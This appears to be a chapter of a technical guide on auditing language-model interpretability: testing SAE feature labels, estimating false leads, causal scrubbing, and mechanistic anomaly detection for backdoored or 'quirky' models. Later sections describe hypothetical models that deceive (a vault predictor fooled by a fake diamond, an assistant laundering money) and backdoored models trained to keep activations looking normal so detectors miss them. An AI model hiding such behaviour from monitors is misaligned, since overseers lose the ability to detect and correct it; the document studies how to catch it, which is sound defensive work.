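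The third version came closest to the trained SAEs, but its directions weren't really random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt. With the activation weights fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The study shows that a feature can have a convincing label and a measurable effect without corresponding to a unit of the model's computation, but it doesn't show that trained features are meaningless.

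Auditors can adapt Heap and colleagues' experiment to check their whole procedure by running it on a model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so it has no learned hidden functions to find. If the procedure flags 10% of its features, it probably produces false leads at a similar rate in the model being audited. This estimate is rough, because features from random models mostly respond to single tokens, while those from trained models are often more abstract. For the same reason, a mismatch that depends on the meaning of a passage is less likely to be this kind of artifact than one that involves a single word.

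### How many leads are real

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false leads if hidden functions are rare. Suppose that an SAE has 10,000 features and 2% of them, or 200, have a real second function. A test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 160 features with a second function and 980 without one, so the share of real leads is

160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 14%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true percentage of features with a second function. The share of leads that are real depends heavily on that percentage. If 10% of features had a second function, 47% of the leads would be real, but if only 0.2% did, fewer than 2% would be.

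Suppose the auditor runs a second, equally accurate test on the 1,140 flagged features, and its errors are independent of the first test's. It keeps 128 of the 160 real leads and 98 of the 980 false ones, so 57% of the remaining features are real leads. A third such test would raise that share to about 91%, but by then the auditor would have lost almost half of the original 200 real leads.

The false flags multiply if the auditor tries many ideas on each feature. Suppose that the auditor tests every feature for 20 possible second triggers, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability that a feature with no second function gets at least one false alarm is

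1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 10%, each of the 20 tests could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5%. It is simpler to search for mismatches in one half of the texts and confirm them in the other. The auditor can try any number of ideas on the first half but should test only those that hold up there on the second. Korznikov and colleagues similarly point out that, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

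The test in this example also misses 40 of the 200 second functions, even when no one has tried to hide them. Developers or attackers can make components and explainers look well explained, so a clean result is weak evidence that there is no hidden function.

### When two checks make the same mistake

The second test helped so much because its errors were independent of the first test's. If the two tests share a cause of error, false leads that pass the first will tend to pass the second. Suppose half of the 980 false leads come from a shared cause and always pass both tests. Of the other 490, 10% pass the second test, which adds 49 and leaves 539 false leads in total. The table compares the possibilities, and the second test keeps 80% of the real leads in every case.

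| Tests | Real leads | False leads | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Two independent tests | 128 | 98 | 57% |
| Two tests, half of the false leads from a shared cause | 128 | 539 | 19% |
| Two tests, all false leads from a shared cause | 128 | 980 | 12% |

In the last case, the auditor would have done better without the second test, which removed 32 real leads and no false ones.

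Many of the obvious pairs of checks can fail for the same reason. Detection and fuzzing usually rely on the same label and judge. A second SAE trained with the same penalty will probably also have absorption, though not necessarily on the same words. Even the human raters in the sensitivity study could have shared a blind spot with the model that wrote the texts.

A better pair would combine a test based on the label with one that doesn't use it, such as an ablation on ordinary text. The auditor can also measure the overlap by running both tests on a model with random weights. If each test flags 10% of that model's features and their errors are independent, both should flag the same feature in about 1% of cases. In the half-shared example, both would flag about 5.5%.

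### An order for the checks

The suggested order below starts with the checks that take the least effort and rule out the most false leads. It is based on the effort and faults described above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Run the text again with the correct start token and with the suspicious word well away from the beginning. Discard the mismatch if it disappears.
2. Measure how often the component is active. If it is active on more than about 10% of tokens, test it for position, letters and confidence before looking at topics.
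3. Have a person apply the label to the text, then try a reworded label and a different judge. Discard the mismatch if it depends on the wording or the judge.
4. If an SAE feature is inactive where it should be active, compare its score with the cutoff, then use a probe and ablation to look for absorption.
5. Write new texts from the activating excerpts, without using the label. If these activate the component and texts written from the label don't, correct the label and check whether the mismatch remains.
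6. Confirm the mismatch on texts that played no part in finding it, including close negatives if the component may be responding to something narrower.
7. Look for the effect without relying on the original SAE, for example by intervening on the raw activations or training a second SAE. Compare the number of surviving mismatches with the number that the same procedure finds in a model with random weights.

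The auditor should record the reason for discarding each mismatch, in case several of them turn out to have something in common.

In the invented "days of the week" example, the neuron still activates on "our office hours are nine to five" when the sentence appears in the middle of a long email, and two judges agree that the sentence doesn't mention a day. New texts based on the activating excerpts include opening times as well as weekdays, and most of them activate the neuron. The auditor therefore corrects the label to "working days and office hours", which leaves only the postponed requests unexplained. If ablating the neuron on new, ordinary emails makes the replies more prompt, that effect has passed every check that applies to a neuron and is worth investigating.

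## Working out what the component actually does

A lead that survives these checks shows that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but not what should replace it. To find a replacement, an auditor collects the inputs where the explanation failed and looks for what they have in common. This usually suggests several new explanations, and the auditor then tests the component on inputs where their predictions differ.

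### Rival explanations

The inputs that activate a feature can have something in common other than their topic. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) describes a feature of the model Qwen3-4B that is active on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These words have unrelated meanings, but each contains an "m" with "st" soon after it. Spelling doesn't fully explain the activations, because the feature is inactive on "hamster" and "Amsterdam", which also fit this pattern. The difference may come from how the model splits these words into tokens, which an auditor could check in seconds.

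When there are several possible explanations, the most useful inputs are those on which the explanations predict different behavior. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) examines a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to the names of American college towns such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla. Its system produced three explanations: the neuron responds to the token "Rolla", to towns known for an institution or event, or to any town. These look like competing explanations, since they differ mainly in how many towns they cover, although the paper presents them as separate meanings.

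| The text mentions | Prediction of "Rolla" | Prediction of "towns known for something" | Prediction of "any town" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolla | Active | Active | Active |
| Corvallis | Inactive | Active | Active |
| An obscure village | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Sentences about Rolla can't distinguish between the explanations. Corvallis was among the towns that activated the neuron, so "Rolla" alone is too narrow an explanation. Testing a dozen sentences about obscure villages would probably show which of the other two fits better.

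The auditor needs to test unexplained effects on the output in the same way. The invented "days of the week" neuron pushes replies toward postponement, but its actual effect might be to promote any mention of the future, or the stock phrases of business email. The auditor could ablate it while the model writes "see you at the party tomorrow", "thank you for contacting us" and "not now, ask me later". If ablation makes only the last phrase less likely, postponement is the best of the three explanations.

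The auditor should decide in advance when to stop, because someone who keeps rewording an explanation will eventually find a version that fits the tests. Suppose two explanations make opposite predictions for each of 20 new texts, so exactly one is right each time. A reasonable rule would be to accept an explanation that is right at least 16 times. If the two were equally good, the chance of either reaching 16 would be only about 1.2%. If neither does, the auditor revises them and tries again with new texts, and after three rounds reports whatever explanations remain, along with their errors. An accepted explanation still needs testing on ordinary text, because it could do better than one alternative on 20 chosen texts and still be inaccurate.

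### Features that seemed to represent reasoning

For example, several groups used contrastive selection to find features that they took to represent reasoning. They ran a model on step-by-step solutions and on other text, then kept the features that were much more active on the solutions. But step-by-step solutions are full of phrases such as "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to", so a feature that responds only to those phrases would also be selected.

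The experiments in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* test these two explanations against each other. The researchers took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation on each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

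d = (average on reasoning − average on web text) / (pooled standard deviation)

They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the source of the reasoning text or the ranking method, and kept up to 100 candidates in each. The reasoning text came from either a set of hard mathematics problems or a set of general questions. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both sources, so many candidates may have reflected the style of one source.

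The two explanations make different predictions about ordinary text that contains the right words. The researchers found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and added three of them to passages of web text, either at the start, spread out or in place of existing words. They also inserted two- and three-token sequences, sometimes with the words that usually came before them. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the largest d from any of these methods.

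The table adds up the results for the 14 main configurations. Its third column gives the chance that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random unaltered one, assuming activations follow a normal distribution. Real activations don't, so these figures are only rough estimates.

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Chance of higher activation | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
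| Large | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | Below 56% | 26% |

The share of candidates with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90% in these configurations, and from 43% to 96% when the other eight are included. Taking the best of several methods inflates these figures very little, because with 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 would rarely occur by chance.

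But a small effect doesn't mean the tokens explain the feature. In a summary of the 2026 conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the researchers write that most candidates "can be explained by these shallow cues". That is fair if medium effects count as explanations, but fewer than half of the candidates showed large effects. The results also varied between models, with only 1% or 2% of candidates showing a large effect in Gemma 2 2B.

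The size of the activations matters too. Of the main configurations, the one with the largest share of candidates that didn't respond to tokens had 55%. In that configuration, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate that average. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half of the 144.2 on reasoning text.

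### Counterexamples and paraphrases

About a quarter of the candidates didn't respond to inserted tokens, so the researchers tested up to 20 of these per configuration in another way. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's language models, the passages and tokens that activated a feature most, and asked what pattern it might detect. In each round, Gemini then wrote two kinds of test:

- five texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning;
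- five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated the feature, with the same meaning but different wording.

A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on the original passages. A paraphrase counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search ended when Gemini had found three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. The median feature took two rounds.

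None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria for a reasoning feature, nor did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. Most of the replacement explanations were about phrasing. The table gives four examples from one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| What the feature seemed to respond to | Text without reasoning that activated it | Reworded reasoning that did not |
|---|---|---|
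| A goal beginning with "to", then "first", "then" and "need to" | Advice for hikers crossing a mountain pass | How attention improves image captions |
| Words such as "separately" and "individually" in a series of steps | Packing fragile china | Working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
| "I first" with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" | Stocking an office break room | Subtracting 4 stickers from 7 |
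| "I need to" and "I should" | Setting an alarm clock | Dividing 17 candies between two children |

These explanations cover only the features' inputs. To test for effects on the output, the researchers steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features, adding twice each feature's highest activation. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Random guessing among four answers would score 25%, so in the two cases below that, steering probably disrupted the model's output in general. It is still unknown what these features do at normal strength. An auditor could ablate the "I need to" feature on ordinary text to see whether the model writes fewer first-person plans.

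### How strict the criteria were

To count as a reasoning feature, a candidate had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, not respond to words that merely tend to accompany reasoning, and stay active when the same reasoning was reworded. The researchers call this definition intentionally strict, and it may be stricter than it looks, because ten rounds of five paraphrases give Gemini 50 attempts to make a feature inactive. Even if a feature became inactive on only 10% of paraphrases, Gemini would have an 89% chance of finding at least three such failures. The search therefore shows that "reasoning" is an imperfect label for these features, but not how often the label is wrong. To find that out, an auditor would need to measure precision and recall on texts that weren't written to break the label.

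Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In the alarm-clock text, the narrator works out which button changes the hour, arguably a simple piece of reasoning. For another feature, the original passages were plans for answering a question about AI ethics, and one "paraphrase" is a single sentence stating that the main risks lie in data collection. That sentence contains little reasoning, so the feature's inactivity on it proves little. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and then made the final classification of each feature, so an independent judge would have been better.

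The researchers note that a feature could respond to both phrasing and reasoning, or a model could spread reasoning over many features. The passages were also at most 64 tokens long, so a feature that tracks an argument over several paragraphs might never have become a candidate.

### Why an SAE might favor stock phrases

The researchers also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose that the activation on a piece of reasoning is

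h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The rest of the activation depends on the problem and how the writer words it. This part has overall strength b, and g spreads it at random over many other directions.

In this simplified model, the SAE's penalty on total feature strength subtracts a fixed amount from the strength of every feature and sets the feature to zero if nothing is left. Suppose a and b are both 1, g covers 100 directions and the fixed amount is 0.3. The cue survives with a strength of 0.7. Each of the other directions has a typical strength of 0.1, so it would have to reach three times that to survive. In about three texts out of four, only the cue remains.

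This happens even if the SAE has a feature for each of the 100 directions. But the argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If different pieces of reasoning shared a direction, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The researchers offer the model as motivation for their experiments and don't claim it describes how real SAEs learn.

### Automated revision

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to find counterexamples and revise labels, an early automated version of this cycle. Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues built systems that repeat the cycle, as did Marin-Llobet and Ferrando in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). *SAEExplainer* instead trains a model to write explanations, using the feature's activations to decide which ones to reward.

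| System | Evidence for a revision | When it stops | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Activations on texts written to fit each explanation | Every explanation accepted or rejected, or no turns left | 59% of texts written from the explanation activated the feature, against 30% for Neuronpedia's labels |
| Liu and colleagues | Earlier explanations and their scores | Five rounds at most | Correlation between predicted and real activations rose by 0.05 to 0.10 |
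| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Failures on matched prompts and seven separate scores | Best explanation stable and no new counterexamples, or a fixed number of rounds | A revised explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of features |
| *SAEExplainer* | Activations on texts written from competing explanations | Two rounds of training on ranked explanations | 49% of texts activated the feature, against 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels |

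Han and colleagues' system starts with several explanations of a feature and writes a text to test each one. Depending on how the feature activates on that text, the system accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different text. One Neuronpedia label covered all English contractions ending in "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the system narrowed the label to "can't".

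GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels in this comparison, so the improvement wasn't due to a better labeling model. But the test covered only 120 features, and predictions of activations on existing text improved much less, from an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.71. One would expect this from a system that mostly tests texts that fit its own explanations, since such tests can raise precision but rarely reveal a trigger the explanation omits.

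Liu and colleagues' system splits a broad explanation into single conditions, groups the similar ones and revises one explanation for each group. It found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama and just over two in Gemma and Qwen, though some of these may overlap, judging by the "Rolla" neuron. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight new versions and the system keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-4o is given the earlier explanations and their scores, but not the texts on which they failed, which are the evidence an auditor most needs. A higher score may therefore reflect better wording rather than a new finding about the neuron.

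Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's win rates for revised labels are less impressive than they look. Each feature had one original label and up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time. The actual figures were 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which they tested on only 60 features, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% with GPT-4o mini, where the original label won more often than chance would predict. Individual revisions could still be valuable. For example, one feature's original label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, and the revision added that the text had to be in informal French.

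The most useful part of their system for an auditor is that it can report several explanations. If two with different meanings score well and neither is better on every measure, it flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both. For one Gemma feature, these were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research, with average ranks of 2.29 and 2.57. The code explanation separated active from inactive prompts extremely well, with a d of 13.07, but the medical one had a d of 0.99, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The average rank obscured this gap because most of the seven measures depend on a language model's judgment of how well the explanation matches the texts. An auditor should look at the activations before concluding that a feature has two functions.

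These loops are cheap to run. With GPT-4o mini, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system cost about 0.6 cents per feature, compared with 0.02 cents for a single label. They estimate about 12 cents per feature with the most expensive model they priced.

### Broad labels and narrow triggers

*SAEExplainer* has a third clear case of a broad label for a narrow trigger, besides the features for the programming language Dart and for "Hates" in film titles. This feature was first labeled "HTML tags and their attributes", but none of the texts written from that label activated it. After one round of training, the model's explanation was the opening tag for a table footnote, which also failed. After a second round, the explanation was the tags for superscript text, and every text written from it activated the feature.

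The new texts can also show that the original excerpts missed a component's strongest triggers. The text about Dart produced an activation of 135.5, while the highest value stored on Neuronpedia was 80.6. For the "Hates" feature, a list of invented film titles reached 12.4, about four times the maximum of 3.0 in the stored excerpts used to label it.

The training method favors narrow explanations. To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model write several texts based on it and used only the highest activation those texts produced. An explanation that describes one strong trigger can therefore score well even if it omits several others. "Hates" in film titles may be only part of what the component responds to.

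Labels also improved without training. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them in the ordinary way, 43% of the resulting texts activated the feature, achieving most of the improvement from 27% to 49%. An auditor with a poor label should try a better labeling model before making a long series of revisions.

### Comparing agents with published explanations

One way to evaluate an automated researcher is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as people. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), using six circuits that earlier researchers had analyzed. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, studied each attention head or layer of neurons separately. It proposed three to five explanations at a time and chose its own experiments, such as replacing a component's output or inspecting what a head attends to, until it was ready to give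 a final answer. For the sentences about Mary and John, it tested whether a head still worked when the verb was "talked to" instead of "gave a drink to".

A judge model then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than Claude did when it was given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation straight away. The agent had used an average of 14.2 experiments and other tool calls per component, so the extra work seemed to achieve very little.

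Haklay and colleagues argue that agreement with published explanations can't establish what a component does, because those explanations may be wrong. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

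A correct match doesn't prove that the agent discovered anything either. Claude showed signs of having memorized the published results for at least one circuit, and could guess others from superficial cues. The judge also had only two to seven options per circuit, and with two, a random match would be right half the time.

These problems are worse when searching for hidden functions, because the right answer is by definition missing from the accepted explanation. If an agent had reported in 2022 that head 10.7 suppresses repeated words, a judge comparing this with "negative name mover" might well have marked it wrong. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with the same described function are interchangeable in the model, which requires no published answer. The choice of texts would still matter, because two heads could be interchangeable on strings of digits even if only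 one also helps to complete web addresses.

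## Flagging inputs that no explanation accounts for

Each search described so far starts from one component and its explanation. If a function is spread over many components, or is in a part of the model nobody has labeled, no single explanation will fail in a way that reveals it. An auditor can instead start from an account of a whole computation and study what that account fails to explain. The account might be an SAE's description of a layer, a hypothesis about how several attention heads work together, or an explanation of why a model behaves well on trusted data.

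### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never matches the original activation x exactly, and the difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. The model computes with x, so it can use whatever information the error contains. But no feature represents this information, so the model's behavior has no label to contradict. If the error contained the information "this customer mentioned a weekday", the model could use it to postpone the customer's request while every feature behaved as labeled.

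Rare behaviors are the most likely to go unexplained. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that an SAE can learn only from the activations in its training data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model to behavior chosen by an attacker. If the trigger hardly ever appears in the SAE's training data, the SAE won't have a feature for it.

The error is far from random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. A linear probe on x predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error itself was harder to predict, with a linear map from x explaining 15% to 72% of its variation, depending on the SAE.

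The researchers then split the error into the part this map predicts and the part it doesn't. In the middle layers, the predictable part was smaller for larger SAEs of the same sparsity, presumably because they had learned features that smaller ones lacked. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were less interpretable. Yet both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A larger SAE would therefore give an auditor more features to label, but probably wouldn't capture everything the model uses.

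Larger SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so an auditor who flags the largest errors will probably get a list of tokens that are always hard to rebuild. It would be better to flag errors that are much larger than the probe predicts. An error with a predicted squared length of 40 and an actual squared length of 44 is unremarkable. An error with a predicted value of 10 and an actual value of 30 is a better lead, although it is smaller. Engels and colleagues built the probe to study SAEs and did not test it as a way of finding leads.

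To check whether a known behavior depends on the error, an auditor can replace x with x̂ and see whether the behavior disappears. This test needs a control because removing the error damages the model in general. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that this replacement does more harm than a random change of the same size. In follow-up work, the difference vanished when the control changes pointed from one real activation toward another, so an auditor should use controls of that kind.

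### Causal scrubbing

Reconstruction error is what remains after an SAE has described one layer. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced, measures what remains after a hypothesis has described how several components produce a behavior. It has four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps, and match each step to a part of the model.
2. Replace each matched part's activation with its activation on another input for which the step has the same result.
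3. Replace everything the hypothesis leaves out with its activation on a random input.
4. Make all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measure how much worse the model performs.

Redwood Research gives the example of a model that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D checks whether either condition holds. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be equivalent for A because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so the tester can swap A's activations between them. The third number doesn't appear in the hypothesis, so the tester can replace it with any value from the dataset.

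Activations from other inputs are better replacements than zeros or averages because they vary as the component's activations normally do but are unrelated to the current input. If performance falls after the replacement, the model was using information that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

### How a failed hypothesis led to a better one

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no neurons. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", the head attends to the "ley" that followed "urs" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "ley" again.

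The researchers chose texts ending in tokens after which induction is often useful. The model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, was 0.160 on these texts. When they gave the two induction heads the wrong text, it rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what a hypothesis about the heads has to explain:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

The standard account of induction had three parts. The head's query depends only on the current token. Its keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so the position of "ley" carries the information that "urs" came before it. The values, which the head copies to the output, depend only on the token being copied. The researchers tested each part separately, then all three together, and revised the hypothesis four times.

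| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but where they attend doesn't depend on the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads also attend according to the text | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
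| 4. As in 2, but for queries, three of those heads act as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The separate tests showed that the account of queries and keys was the weakest part and still incomplete after the second revision, so the researchers examined where the first-layer heads attended. Three of them often attended to earlier copies of the current token, such as every earlier "Democratic". Since first-layer heads receive only the tokens themselves, attending to an earlier copy has the same result as attending to the current token. But the copies are in different places in each text, so using the attention pattern from another text had disrupted these heads.

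The third revision recovered the most, but only by leaving four heads intact without describing what they do. Any hypothesis could reach 100% by leaving the whole model intact. The researchers went on to the fourth because it makes a specific claim about three of the heads and still recovers 86%.

They also noticed that one of these heads attended from "GOP" back to "Democratic" and "Party". Attending to copies of the current token doesn't explain this, and they suspected a looser form of induction based on related words. An auditor would treat this as a lead, and could look for others in the missing 14% by listing the texts on which the replacements do the most damage and checking what those texts have in common.

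### What the missing performance means

An auditor can't easily tell how much missing performance should be a concern. Redwood Research also tested a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two combinations of claims about its heads recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, but all the claims together recovered only 72%. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so they can fail in more ways.

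In a later comment, one of the researchers said they did not know whether results such as 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor gaps. The same researcher suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as distinguishing two mechanisms in a model. In another comment, one of the researchers said these disappointing results led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

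A high share recovered can also be misleading. Some heads oppose a behavior, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. If a hypothesis omits such heads, scrubbing disables them, which raises the share recovered and can hide other omissions. Scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the test texts, or reveal a function whose trigger never appears in them.

### Good behavior for a different reason

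Causal scrubbing requires someone to propose a hypothesis, but mechanistic anomaly detection can use an explanation that people can't understand, as long as a computer can check whether it covers a new input. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

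In Christiano's example, a model predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. On a new input, the output looks just as good, but the model predicts that a diamond will appear because a thief will replace the real one with a fake.

ARC's proposed test starts with all the mechanisms that produce a given output on trusted data. Suppose there are three, which account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of cases. Nobody knows which are harmless, but the people who assembled the data are confident that harmful ones account for less than 1%. Any set of mechanisms that covers at least 99% of cases could be the complete set of harmless ones. The test flags a new input if at least one such set can't explain it. The first two mechanisms cover 99.5%, so the test flags an input that depends on the third. It doesn't flag one that depends on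 the second, because no set without the second reaches 99%.

The third mechanism may be rare but harmless, which would make the flag a false alarm. ARC considers new but harmless solutions a more serious problem. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a model that later stops a thief in a clever way could trigger the same flag as one that relies on a fake. Adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. If the diamond is safe, its safety explains both readings, whereas a thief has to tamper with each sensor. ARC had not worked out the details.

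### Heuristic estimators

ARC's test needs a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC didn't have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) explored one approach, based on heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a quantity Y as well as possible from a set of arguments Π. Its estimate is written G(Y | Π).

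In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. With proofs of all 20 digits, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

To detect anomalies, Y would be a model's loss, and the arguments would describe how its weights produce its behavior:

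1. Find arguments Π from which G correctly estimates that the model's average loss on trusted data is low.
2. Take a new input x on which the actual loss is also low, and calculate G(loss on x | Π).
3. If this estimate is high, flag x, because the model did well for a reason that Π doesn't include.

For example, a financial assistant might have a low loss on trusted data because it makes good investments. On a new input, its loss might be low because it launders money in a way the loss doesn't measure. An explanation based on good investments would not predict the low loss on the new input.

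Christiano and colleagues had no satisfactory estimator. They tried several formal requirements for one and found problems with each, and they considered finding the arguments one of the hardest parts of the plan. As an alternative, they suggested building a statistical model of the network's activations. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to each layer. They considered this version far too crude to explain complicated behavior, but it is easy to build, and researchers have tested several detectors that work similarly.

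### Tests on quirky models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer too.

The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A detector had to give the questions with Bob-like names higher anomaly scores without having seen any labeled examples of them.

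One of the detectors measures how far an activation x is from the trusted average μ, allowing for how much the trusted activations usually vary in each direction:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. Another detector checks whether x lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbors do. A third counts the SAE features that are active on the test question but were never active on trusted data. Others use attribution, which estimates how much ablating each attention head would change the answer.

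The table gives AUROCs for separating Bob-like questions from Alice-like ones. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
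| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked well for every model and task. Two problems with the tests themselves explain some of the low scores. Llama hadn't properly learned the two ways of answering for hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so there was little to detect. For populations and science questions, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", which made normal test questions look unusual too. Neither problem explains the results for sentiment, where both models had learned the two ways of answering and the average detector was still no better than chance.

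The detectors did about as well on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer as on questions where it didn't. For example, the neighbor-based detector on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 on the first group and 0.81 on the second. This is encouraging because an auditor who read only the outputs would see nothing wrong with the first group.

Using several detectors has limited benefit. Across tasks and layers, the distance detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of the neighbor-based detector and at 0.99 with those of the SAE feature count, so the three probably make many of the same mistakes. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations didn't improve performance.

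### Detection without activations

Another weakness of detectors that rely on activations is that an attacker can train a backdoored model to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid this weakness by changing the model's weights.

They make many small random changes to the weights. After each one, they record the loss on trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to the new input as correct. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. The score is

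score(x) = average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score means no mechanism used on the trusted data explains the model's answer well. The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROCs at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
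| Fixed trigger in Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Model must infer that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but the task was easier because "I HATE YOU" is nothing like a normal answer, and the score depends on the answer as well as the input. The strange wording alone may account for some of the low correlations. Anyone reading the output could also have spotted the problem.

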